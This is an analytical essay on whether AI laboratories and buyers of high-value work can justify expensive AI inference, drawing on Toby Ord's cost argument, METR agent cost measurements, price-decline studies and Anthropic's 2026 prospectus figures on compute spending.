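# Why high-value work and AI research may tolerate expensive inference

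## The cost objection and the reply to it

Inference is running a trained AI model on a task, as opposed to training it. Each answer costs money because it ties up chips and uses electricity, and the cost grows with the amount of text the model takes in and produces. Developers count and price that text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. A chat reply might use a thousand tokens. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, can use many times that because it opens files, runs programs, checks the output and tries again.

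The cost objection holds that AI able to do human work will at first be too expensive for most employers to run, so transformative AI (AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution) will come later than the abilities of the best systems would suggest. The reply is that the buyers who matter most can pay far more than an ordinary wage. These buyers are AI laboratories automating their own research and anyone who needs very highly paid or scarce expertise. On this view, cost mainly delays the automation of lower-paid work.

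### Training once, inference every time

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared training a model to putting an employee through school and university, and inference to the time the employee then spends on the job. An employer who wants a better report for a client can look for someone with more schooling or let the same person spend a hundred minutes on it instead of ten, and both tend to work. But a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every customer, whereas the extra inference has to be paid for again with each report.

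Ord had set out the cost objection in February 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), and an appendix to that essay puts the difference into symbols. Leave out constant factors and the later stages of training, and the computing that a model uses over its lifetime is roughly

N × D + d × N × I

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, d is the number of times people use the model, and I is the number of tokens it generates each time. Ord's rough values for a GPT-4-class model are a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens, and a thousand tokens per answer. With these values, running costs overtake training costs after ten billion answers, and Ord understood that commercial frontier models usually pass that point.

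Making every answer ten times as long multiplies the lifetime cost of a mass-market model by nearly ten. But if a model only has to answer one question, the answer could run to trillions of tokens before its cost was noticeable next to the cost of training. So the objection is strongest against mass use, and much weaker against a developer that already has a trained model and one question it badly wants answered.

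### Ord's argument

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model whose score on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more computing on each question. Soon afterwards, press reports described leading laboratories as disappointed with their bigger training runs. Ord asked what would happen if most further progress came from using more computing on each question. He argued that each tenfold increase in inference could make a system up to ten times more expensive to use, so the world might go through an initial period in which human-level AI exists but costs more than the equivalent human labour. Under earlier trends, by contrast, the first such systems would have cost much less than people, and their owners would have deployed them at a large profit and used that profit to rent chips for more copies.

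Ord told 80,000 Hours that when a developer uses more inference to get the benefit of a tenfold increase in pre-training (the first, large stage of training), every use costs about ten times what it otherwise would have. His essay's rule of thumb gives nearly the same figure. It treats a tenfold increase in inference as equal to 0.7 of an order of magnitude of pre-training, so matching ten times the pre-training takes about 27 times the inference. But a model with ten times the pre-training is about three times as large and costs about three times as much per token. Dividing 27 by a little over three shows that each use costs between eight and nine times as much with the extra inference as with the larger model.

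In the interview, Ord supposed that transformative effects need ten thousand times the computing behind GPT-4. If all of that increase came from inference, a system that would otherwise cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour.

The more compute each copy of a model uses, the fewer copies a given set of chips can run. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could later run "millions" of copies of it. If each copy needs a hundred times as much compute for inference, the same chips can take on only 1% as many tasks.

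Ord hedged these claims. He proposed asking, for each job, whether the first system that does it better than people will cost more or less than the wage for that job. The October revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) still claims only that there may be a period in which the system costs more. Ord does not expect prices to stay high, either. In the interview, he described a system that starts at $10,000 an hour and halves in price every few months, with new groups of users adopting it at each step. He also warned that the price must stop falling at some point, possibly while the system is still too expensive for almost every task.

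How long a delay this implies depends on where prices start and how fast they fall. Ord sought the starting price in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. If that pace held, $10,000 an hour would become $100 an hour in two to three years. Ord also allowed for a large exception: laboratories can use the extra inference during training, teaching a cheaper model with the expensive answers, and that could bring transformative AI closer.

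### The reply, in three claims

The reply contains three claims, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

1. Some buyers can pay far more than typical wages for a result.
2. AI research is among the things worth buying at such prices.
3. The date of transformative AI depends on the automation of research, and AI does not first have to replace workers across the economy.

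Ord accepts, at least in a weak form, that some buyers would pay for expensive inference. He suggested that a six-hour demonstration of superhuman AI before the United Nations General Assembly could be worth $6 million, at $1 million an hour. He also imagined an AI company using a million times the normal inference on some important work of its own. A single such buyer makes the claim true, so the claim proves little by itself. Revenue also depends on how many customers accept the higher price. If the price rises tenfold and a fifth of customers stay, revenue doubles. If fewer than a tenth stay, revenue falls, and selling the service does little to pay for more chips. The relevant evidence is commercial, and includes what software companies do when their AI bills exceed the budget, what people pay for the solution of an open mathematical problem, and whether law firms, banks and customer-service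 departments ever pay more for AI than the wage of a person doing the same work.

An AI laboratory already has its chips, so the relevant cost of running research agents on them is the opportunity cost rather than the list price of inference. The opportunity cost is whatever the chips would have earned or produced in their best other use. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that laboratories put about 60% of their computing into serving customers, 30% into training the next model and 10% into experiments, though it calls these figures extremely rough. The computing for research agents has to come from one of these uses. If it comes from experiments, which include testing ideas and training trial models, the laboratory has more researchers but fewer experiments for them to run. According to the magazine, experiments already limit research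 output.

So a laboratory could afford any inference bill and still not want many agents. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Laboratories' spending on computing and on research agents is more direct evidence.

The reply is stronger when one laboratory is the only user. Reducing millions of copies by a factor of a hundred still leaves tens of thousands, an enormous research staff, while reducing them by a factor of ten thousand leaves hundreds, about the size of a department.

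The boldest of the three claims is about the date. Aschenbrenner (2024), in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, gave a version in which hundreds of millions of human-level AI systems automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, with vastly superhuman systems following soon after. If that is right, nobody has to wait for AI cheap enough to replace an accountant, because better algorithms would bring the price down. But hundreds of millions of copies are plausible only if each copy is cheap to run, and a hundredfold increase in inference per copy would cut the number to millions. This version of the claim therefore assumes the low running cost that the cost objection disputes.

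A smaller workforce might be enough. But a rich buyer's willingness to pay $10,000 an hour doesn't show that it would be, or that faster AI research would then be enough to transform an economy. Answering those questions requires growth models and evidence on what holds research back.

### Expensive compared with what?

AI work can cost more than a typical wage, more than the wage it replaces, or more than the result is worth. An agent at $150 an hour costs more than a typical worker but less than a specialist who bills $600. The replaced wage is the full cost of the person who would otherwise do the task, including overheads. If the work costs more than the result is worth, the buyer should not buy it from a machine or a person. Ord's job-by-job test uses the replaced wage, but people who call AI "more expensive than people" are often comparing it with a typical wage. The two wages can differ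 by a factor of ten or more.

A buyer's willingness to pay for a result is the most the buyer would spend on it, which is usually less than the result is worth. Suppose a piece of analysis is worth $1 million to a company. If the company can readily hire an analyst to do the work equally well for $5,000, it has no reason to pay $6,000 for an AI to do it. A buyer will therefore tolerate expensive inference for high-value work only if the human alternative falls short in some way.

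Buyers may also pay for expensive inference when they need work done sooner than a person could do it, such as fixing a security hole by tonight. Amodei has put current models at ten to a hundred times human speed, but Ord points out that systems which reach human level by generating far more text per task may turn out slower than people. A buyer who is paying for speed therefore needs to check that the system is still faster than a person at the task.

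Scarce talent is probably the most general reason to tolerate expensive inference. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks) argues that finding the right talent is the deepest problem for anyone trying to turn money into results. Talented people are rare, and it takes talent in a field to recognise it in others, so rich buyers often choose the wrong people. That is why investors pay so much to bet on a few founders. A dependable AI expert would be worth a premium to these buyers. But they would still have to judge its work, and someone who cannot tell a good engineer from a bad one may have the same trouble judging the engineer's work.

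Expensive inference may also be worth paying for when work can be done in parallel. With enough chips, forty copies of a model can try forty approaches to a problem over a weekend, while an excellent mathematician can try only one at a time. How much extra it is worth paying for that speed depends on the deadline, since without one the mathematician can work through the same list.

Secrecy can matter for an unannounced product or a takeover bid, because each additional person who knows about it adds to the risk of a leak. A customer who sends the work to an outside provider gains less secrecy than a laboratory running its own model on its own chips. Ord worries about the laboratory, or its government, and named private use of heavily scaled inference, outside the open market, as perhaps the most concerning case.

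Finally, the AI's work may be better than a person's. If no person could match it, there is no human wage to compare its price with, and only the value of the result limits what a buyer would pay. Ord expects extra inference to help most on problems with objectively verifiable answers, such as some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. A buyer can also spend a thousand times the normal amount on one hard problem and the normal amount on everything else. Gains often level off after inference increases by a few orders of magnitude, which limits how much quality a buyer can get from a given model.

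### The cost of a result that someone accepts

A fair comparison between an agent's cost and a wage has to count the agent's failed attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the expected cost of one attempt by the probability that the attempt is correct. If one attempt in four succeeds, a success takes four attempts on average. If a model never succeeds, its cost is infinite on this measure, however cheap its tokens are. The paper compares this cost per success with the cost of hiring a qualified expert, whom it assumes to be right nearly always.

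Their formula has no term for finding out whether an answer is correct. On a benchmark with an answer key that hardly matters, but at work it takes somebody's time. Adding it gives

cost per accepted result = (C + R) / p

where C is the inference cost of an attempt, R is the cost of having a person check it and p is the share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose a hypothetical task would take a skilled person eight hours. Each attempt by an agent costs $400 in inference and $100 in checking, and half of all attempts succeed, so an accepted result costs $500 / 0.5, or $1,000, on average. A person would cost $240 at $30 an hour, $960 at $120 and $1,600 at $200. The agent therefore costs $760 more than the cheapest worker, $40 more than the middle one and $600 less than the most expensive.

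In this case the agent costs slightly more than the person, but a popular measure, the human-equivalent hourly cost, makes it seem less than half as expensive. This measure divides the inference cost of a task by the hours a skilled person would need for it. Here it is $400 / 8, or $50, compared with a wage of $120.

The formula assumes that retries are independent, so that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. In practice, they often aren't. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half the tasks of this kind and never on the rest. Retrying then wastes money, so a sensible buyer tries each task once and gives the failures to a person. If that person charges $200 an hour, the average finished task costs $500 plus half of $1,600, or $1,300, which is still less than the $1,600 it costs to have the person do every task. At $120 an hour, the average is $980, slightly more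 than the $960 it costs to hire the person from the start. The break-even point is still $1,000, but the buyer now needs a person to handle the failures. If no such person exists, half the tasks stay undone however much the buyer spends.

Agents become less competitive on cost as tasks get longer. *Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model from early 2026, builds on an analysis by Ord in which an agent's chance of success halves with every fixed addition to the length of the task. Human cost grows in proportion to length, while the agent's cost per success grows exponentially. If the invented task doubles to sixteen hours, with attempts and checks at twice the price and a success rate of one in four, an accepted result costs $4,000, against $3,200 for the $200-an-hour person. At twenty-four hours it costs $12,000, against $4,800. The first version of the post, later revised after a comment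 from Ord, concluded that price cuts alone cannot do much to extend the length of task at which agents are cheaper than people. That seems too strong for work that people can check partway. Two eight-hour halves, each accepted before the next one starts, cost $2,000 in total, and with checks every eight hours the agent's cost also grows in proportion to length.

The cost of checking can also change which model is cheapest. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tests models as clinicians with simulated patients, and reports estimated inference costs and first-attempt success rates for current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, and the $5 cost of a human check is invented.

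| Model | Inference per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success, no checking | Cost per success, $5 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.09 | 24.3% | $4.49 | $25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.30 | 29.4% | $1.02 | $18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | 28.8% | $0.69 | $18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.09 | 18.9% | $0.48 | $27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.02 | 7.5% | $0.27 | $67 |

Leaving out the cost of checking, the weakest model is the cheapest way to get a success. If each attempt costs $5 to check, it is by far the most expensive, because somebody has to look through about thirteen attempts to find a good one. The success rates are averages over many cases, some surely harder than others, so repeated attempts at one case would not follow them exactly. Still, when a person's time makes up most of the cost, a buyer does best with the model that succeeds most often, and its running cost matters much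 less. Paying more for inference then makes sense if it raises the success rate even a little, but a higher price doesn't guarantee that. Astra, which costs the most to run of the models in the table, succeeds less often than either Claude model.

Suppose the result of the eight-hour task, with independent retries, is worth $10,000 and nobody suitable is available at any wage. A worker's wage then no longer limits what the buyer can reasonably pay. At $1,000 the buyer comes out $9,000 ahead, and the purchase would still make sense if inference cost up to $4,900 an attempt, about twelve times the original figure. If the $200-an-hour person were available, the limit would be $700 an attempt.

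Many real cases must lie between the two. If the same person is free only next month, when the result will be worth $7,000, hiring leaves the buyer with $5,400. An accepted result from the agent today is therefore worth paying up to $4,600 for, which allows $2,200 of inference per attempt.

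## What an hour of agent work costs on software tasks

Ord estimated the starting price from tests by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an engineer two hours, regardless of how long the agent itself takes.

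METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR estimates how long a human expert would take over each task, has the agent attempt the tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which p is one half.

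METR's headline time horizons don't account for cost. METR wants to measure the best performance a model can reach, so it keeps the model running until extra tokens stop helping, and it accepts running past that point. When Ord asked for the cost data, METR warned him that its total spending would be misleading, because it had spent just enough to reach the performance plateau for some models and many times more than necessary for others.

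### Reading a price off METR's curves

METR had published a more useful chart with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots each model's horizon against the money spent on tokens. In December 2025, Ord used it to calculate human-equivalent hourly costs by dividing the money spent by the horizon in human hours. A person's curve on this chart is close to a straight line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves climb steeply at first and then flatten, so their hourly cost depends on how much the buyer spends.

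Ord marked two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. At that point, 1% more spending buys a 1% longer horizon, and beyond it the horizon grows proportionally more slowly than spending. Ord says diminishing returns set in at the sweet spot, though on an S-shaped curve they set in slightly earlier. The "saturation point" marks the start of the plateau, where 10% more spending buys only a 1% longer horizon. Ord concedes that this one-tenth ratio is a somewhat arbitrary choice. At that rate, doubling the budget would lengthen the horizon by about 7%.

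At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour, so every model was cheaper at its sweet spot, most by a wide margin.

Agents cost more per hour on longer tasks. Grok 4's hourly cost rose from $0.40 to $13 by the start of its final plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, or roughly $10 a task, and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or $240 a task. A task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 for each attempt at a task that an engineer would do for $180.

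Half of the attempts at that length fail. If retries are independent, a success from o3 costs $1,050 before anyone checks it, or $700 for each hour of human work. A buyer prepared to pay $1,200 an hour, ten times the engineer's rate, would have had $500 an hour left for checking. But the buyer would have received an hour and a half of ordinary engineering for the money, so only a shortage of engineers or a very tight deadline could have justified the purchase.

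### How far to trust the 2025 figures

Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's. Judging from METR's page, the OpenAI costs still seemed to be estimates based on the prices of o1, an older model, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. At a third of the estimate, o3 at its full horizon would cost about $117 an hour, just under the engineer's rate. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, has a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest, which supports his suspicion.

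The chart also covers few models, and some of its curves jump at the very end because the models didn't submit their answers until then. Those models were presumably making progress while their curves looked flat, so it is hard to tell where the plateau starts. Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their sweet spots. He called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but noted that he had not plotted them against release dates or calculated a correlation. The figures, mostly for 2025 models, are useful for their order of magnitude but are weak evidence of a trend.

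Dividing a budget by a horizon may also overstate the price of ordinary work. The horizon is fitted to tasks of many lengths, so successes on four-hour tasks can raise it even when it is only an hour and a half. Suppose an agent finishes typical 1.5-hour tasks for $5 but needs a budget of $40 a task to pass any four-hour tasks, and those successes lift its horizon to 1.5 hours. Ord's division gives about $27 an hour, but a buyer who has only 1.5-hour tasks would pay about $3 an hour. This problem is smaller at the sweet spots than near the plateau, where the horizon depends more on expensive successes.

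If an agent moves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks and its bill rises tenfold, its hourly cost has not changed. Rising bills therefore don't by themselves mean that AI is becoming less cost-competitive with people.

### Two 2026 models on a problem people still work on

In July 2026, METR (2026) published costs for newer agents and for humans doing the same work. The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR started its agents from step 78, a record from March 2026, so they had to find improvements that a community of skilled people had missed.

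METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to "very roughly" $2,500. It then looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. An agent is the better buy only below that budget.

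The expenditure horizons in six runs ranged from $0 to about $3,000. METR retested the final versions from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and found that their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5% according to The Decoder. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the better models' contributions good enough to merge.

These results allow a rough estimate of the hourly cost of a 2026 model. At 16 hours per 1%, Opus 4.8's gain would have taken a person about 24 hours. The Decoder reports that each run was limited to $10,000. If Opus 4.8 used the full amount, its work cost about $417 per human hour. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, which would leave $1,000 to $3,000 for inference, or roughly $40 to $125 per human hour. METR's figure for a person is $150 per hour. Comparing the full $417 with $150 is somewhat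 unfair to the agents, because the human figure covers only labour while the agents' costs include experiments. METR also thinks its setup wasted money by giving the agents constant access to four machines full of high-end chips.

For a rich buyer, the shape of the curves matters more than the hourly figure. METR expects that a more efficient setup would make a given improvement much cheaper, but doubts that the agents would have found much larger ones. On this problem, a buyer with $100,000 to spend on Opus 4.8 would probably have reached the same plateau, with more money left over. People had already put an estimated $250,000 of effort into the contest, and more human effort could still produce progress at a roughly steady cost.

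The test covered only agents working alone, and people who use agents as tools might do better than either agents or people working alone. METR did not test the newer models Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 reaches similar performance with 26% fewer steps on average, which would make it cheaper to run but would not necessarily raise the level at which its performance plateaus.

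### The price of a fixed level of ability

A buyer who finds an agent too expensive can wait, so the relevant price is what the same performance will cost later, using whichever model is cheapest by then. In a separate note on measures of ability, METR (2026) distinguishes this cost at a fixed score from the score at which a model levels off. Ord's chart covers models near their own limits, and Epoch AI objected that all of them were state of the art when they were released. The chart therefore doesn't show how cheaply later models can do the same work.

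Epoch AI's example comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is a rate of about fivefold a year. That is near the lower end of Epoch AI's overall estimate of very roughly five to ten times a year.

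Epoch AI attributes the fall in prices to several causes. Developers train small models on the worked answers of large ones and train models to reason in fewer words. Engineers find cheaper ways to run a model of a given size, and each generation of chips does more computing per dollar. Epoch AI doubts that all of this can continue at the same pace, because below some size a model may be too small to act as a capable agent however well its developer trains it. Small models trained on the answers of large ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work, so the price of a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of real work.

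Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tested the trend on a larger set of models. They multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell about fivefold a year on graduate-level science questions and nearly twelvefold a year on competition mathematics. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, their central estimate was a 4.7-fold annual fall. That estimate uses only 13 observations, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall to an annual rise of nearly 50%. The software evidence, which matters most here, is therefore consistent with no fall at all in the price of a given level of performance.

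Over the same period, the cost of setting a new record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This cost can rise even while the price of inference falls. In an example from the paper, the price falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, so the record run costs ten times more. Longer tasks cannot explain the rise, since each benchmark's questions stay the same, and the rise lends some support to Ord's argument.

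But Gundlach and colleagues also found that higher spending explained much less of the progress on software than on science questions. Record scores improved 48% faster than scores at constant cost on the science questions, but only 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its successes and failures, improved software performance without directly raising the cost of each run. Again, the sample is very small.

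Zhu (2026) estimates a much slower fall in *The Price of Intelligence*. He combined 21,024 posted prices with ability estimates based on benchmark scores to measure how the price of a token changed for models of equal ability between January 2025 and July 2026. His main estimate is a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The estimated price fell only in 2025, mostly in a few months when cheap new models entered the market.

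Some of the difference comes from averaging over all models on sale, whereas a buyer waiting for prices to fall cares about the cheapest model that is good enough. Yet the price of the cheapest token from a model above a fixed level of ability also fell only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. More of the difference may come from Zhu pricing tokens while the other studies priced results. In the FrontierMath example, an index of token prices would have shown an increase, because the price per token roughly tripled, even though the cost of the score fell by two thirds.

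Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, publishing a result in August 2026 but withdrawing it in a revision because the data did not establish it. His three versions of the per-task index differ on whether the price rose or fell, and every interval includes no change. He had only one count of the tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month, so the index could not reflect a model coming to use fewer tokens per task over time.

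The most recent estimate shows a faster decline than any of these averages. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye wrote for Epoch AI that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. Zhu describes the underlying study as tracking the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. That is close to what a buyer waiting for prices to fall wants to know. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models on that study's cost frontier, so his index can't confirm or refute the figure.

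For a buyer, a reasonable central range is that costs fall by a factor of five to ten a year, if agent work follows the same trend as the benchmarks. Nobody has yet shown that it does for long software tasks, and costs could fall much more slowly.

### How long a buyer has to wait

Suppose an agent that can do a job costs k times what a buyer will pay, and the price of that ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the agent costs k / g^t times what the buyer will pay. The buyer can afford it when that ratio reaches one, which happens after

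t = ln k / ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to several rates of decline. The 40% row uses Zhu's index of token prices as a stand-in for a slow fall in the price of tasks.

| Annual fall in price | Wait if the agent starts at 10 times what the buyer will pay | Wait if it starts at 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
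| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 40% | 4.5 years | 9.0 years |

The wait for an agent to become affordable grows slowly with its starting price. An agent that starts out ten times as expensive takes one more year if prices fall tenfold a year, and 1.4 more years if they fall fivefold.

The same arithmetic shows how much sooner a buyer who will pay more can start. If one buyer will pay ten times as much as another, the first buyer's k is a tenth of the second's, and their waits differ by ln 10 / ln g. This difference doesn't depend on the starting price, as long as both buyers have to wait. If the price falls by a factor of five to ten a year, the first buyer starts only 1.0 to 1.4 years earlier. For Ord's imagined system at $10,000 an hour, an employer who will pay the engineer's $120 waits 1.9 to 2.7 years, and a laboratory that will pay $1,200 waits 0.9 to 1.3 years.

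Some buyers' ability to pay more therefore matters most if prices fall slowly, which is also when the cost objection is strongest. If prices fall quickly, high costs delay ordinary employers by a couple of years at most, and laboratories gain about a year on them. If prices fall by only 40% a year, a buyer who can pay ten times more starts four and a half years earlier, so it matters a great deal whether AI research is worth the higher price. A one-year head start is much less significant, though it could still matter if a laboratory used it to make the next systems better or cheaper.

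Failed attempts and human checking lengthen the wait for inference to become cheap enough. At its full horizon, o3 cost $525 an attempt in Ord's chart and succeeded half the time at work that an engineer would do for $180. If retries are independent and checking is free, success takes two attempts on average, so the buyer can spend at most $90 on each. The $525 cost is 5.8 times that limit, and the wait is 9 to 13 months at the central rates. If checking each attempt takes $30 of someone's time, only $60 is left for inference, and the wait becomes 11 to 16 months. If checking costs more than $90 an attempt, the agent would cost more than the engineer even if inference were free.

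The formula also assumes that some existing system can do the job at some price, which may not hold for the hardest work. METR notes that new models often reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached on any budget. In those cases, even a rich buyer has to wait for the new model.

Finally, k may change from one generation of models to the next. If the price of the newest ability rises threefold a year relative to what buyers will pay, and prices then fall tenfold a year, each year's new ability takes about six months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. A year of progress at the frontier then takes about 1.5 years to reach a buyer with a fixed budget. With the least favourable of these rates, an 18-fold annual rise in launch prices and a fivefold annual fall afterwards, it takes about 2.8 years. The lag between what agents can do and what most employers can afford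 would then widen, as Ord predicted. This assumes that launch prices for agent work rise as fast as the cost of record benchmark runs, and that buyers keep paying for record performance.

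## What AI laboratories spend on compute and research agents

The laboratories that develop the newest AI abilities have the most obvious reason to pay for them. Outsiders long relied on leaks and guesses about what the leading American laboratories spent on research. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public. The main document is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed on 26 October. The company added its results for July to September in an amendment on 2 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced the close of the share sale on 20 November.

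### Where Anthropic's compute went

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, after subtracting the cost of serving customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost.

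| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The prospectus does not separate research agents from training. The last row covers an agent testing a new training method, the trial run it launches, and the huge training run that produces the next Claude. The $5.93 billion is therefore good evidence that a laboratory tolerates costly compute for research, but not direct evidence that it tolerates costly agents, because agents could account for most of the sum or very little of it.

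Spending on training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. Inference Magazine's guess that laboratories use about 60% of their computing to serve customers looks far too high for Anthropic, where serving took at most 27% of compute spending. Shares of spending and computing can differ because prices vary between chips and contracts, but for serving to make up 60% of the computing, research compute would have to cost about four times as much per unit as serving compute.

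Ord observed that commercial frontier models usually cost more to run than to train, and this may still hold for each model. But a laboratory's research budget also covers experiments, failed runs and models it has yet to sell.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September, more than in the whole first half of the year, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). About half of that, $5.0 billion, went on capacity rented at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into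 a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

Anthropic paid well above its usual price to rent chips immediately, and it expects to rent more this way in the near term. This is what we would expect if high-value work and AI research can justify expensive inference, although Anthropic has not disclosed whether it used the chips for customers or for its own researchers.

Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), about half of this falls due before the end of 2030. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone would cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. The total includes a deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, that Anthropic can leave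 on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027. Even so, the company plainly expects to find uses for far more compute than it has now.

### Compute against staff

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Dividing the $5.93 billion by that headcount gives about $1.1 million per employee for six months. The average for the first half was probably higher, because headcount had grown by about 170% over the year to September and the company presumably had fewer employees in the spring.

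The operating totals put an upper limit on what those people cost. Anthropic's operating expenses in the first half were about $17.0 billion, including $8.0 billion for things other than compute. Of that $8.0 billion, the margins that Tom's Hardware calculates imply that a little over $3 billion went to partner fees and marketing. That leaves about $4.9 billion, or up to $5.5 billion if the marketing figure already includes the compute for free users. The remainder covered all staff outside sales and marketing, along with offices, lawyers and everything else. Even if all of it had gone to pay, Anthropic would have spent more on compute for training, research and internal use.

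Researchers need most research compute to do their work, so Anthropic did not buy it in place of hiring more people. At an invented cost of $1 million a year for each researcher, $5.93 billion would have employed nearly 12,000 of them for six months, more than twice Anthropic's entire staff, but they would have had no chips on which to test their ideas.

Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic, Minimax and Z.ai. The last two are Chinese companies that published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures predate the prospectus. Epoch AI took them from press reports of Anthropic's own projections and could not separate staff costs from other costs.

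| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research and training compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |

Minimax spent about 3 times as much on research and training compute as on staff, Z.ai about 2.5 times as much, and Anthropic at least 1.4 times as much. Anthropic's later accounts show total compute spending of $7.3 billion for 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion.

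Less is public about OpenAI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites figures that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. They show that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, and that close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Those payments covered both research and customer use, so they can't be used to compare spending on research compute with spending on staff. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research team at the chip designer Nvidia, has said that his team's compute costs far exceed its staff costs. He was describing only one team, and its employer makes the chips, but his remark is consistent with the accounts of the other companies.

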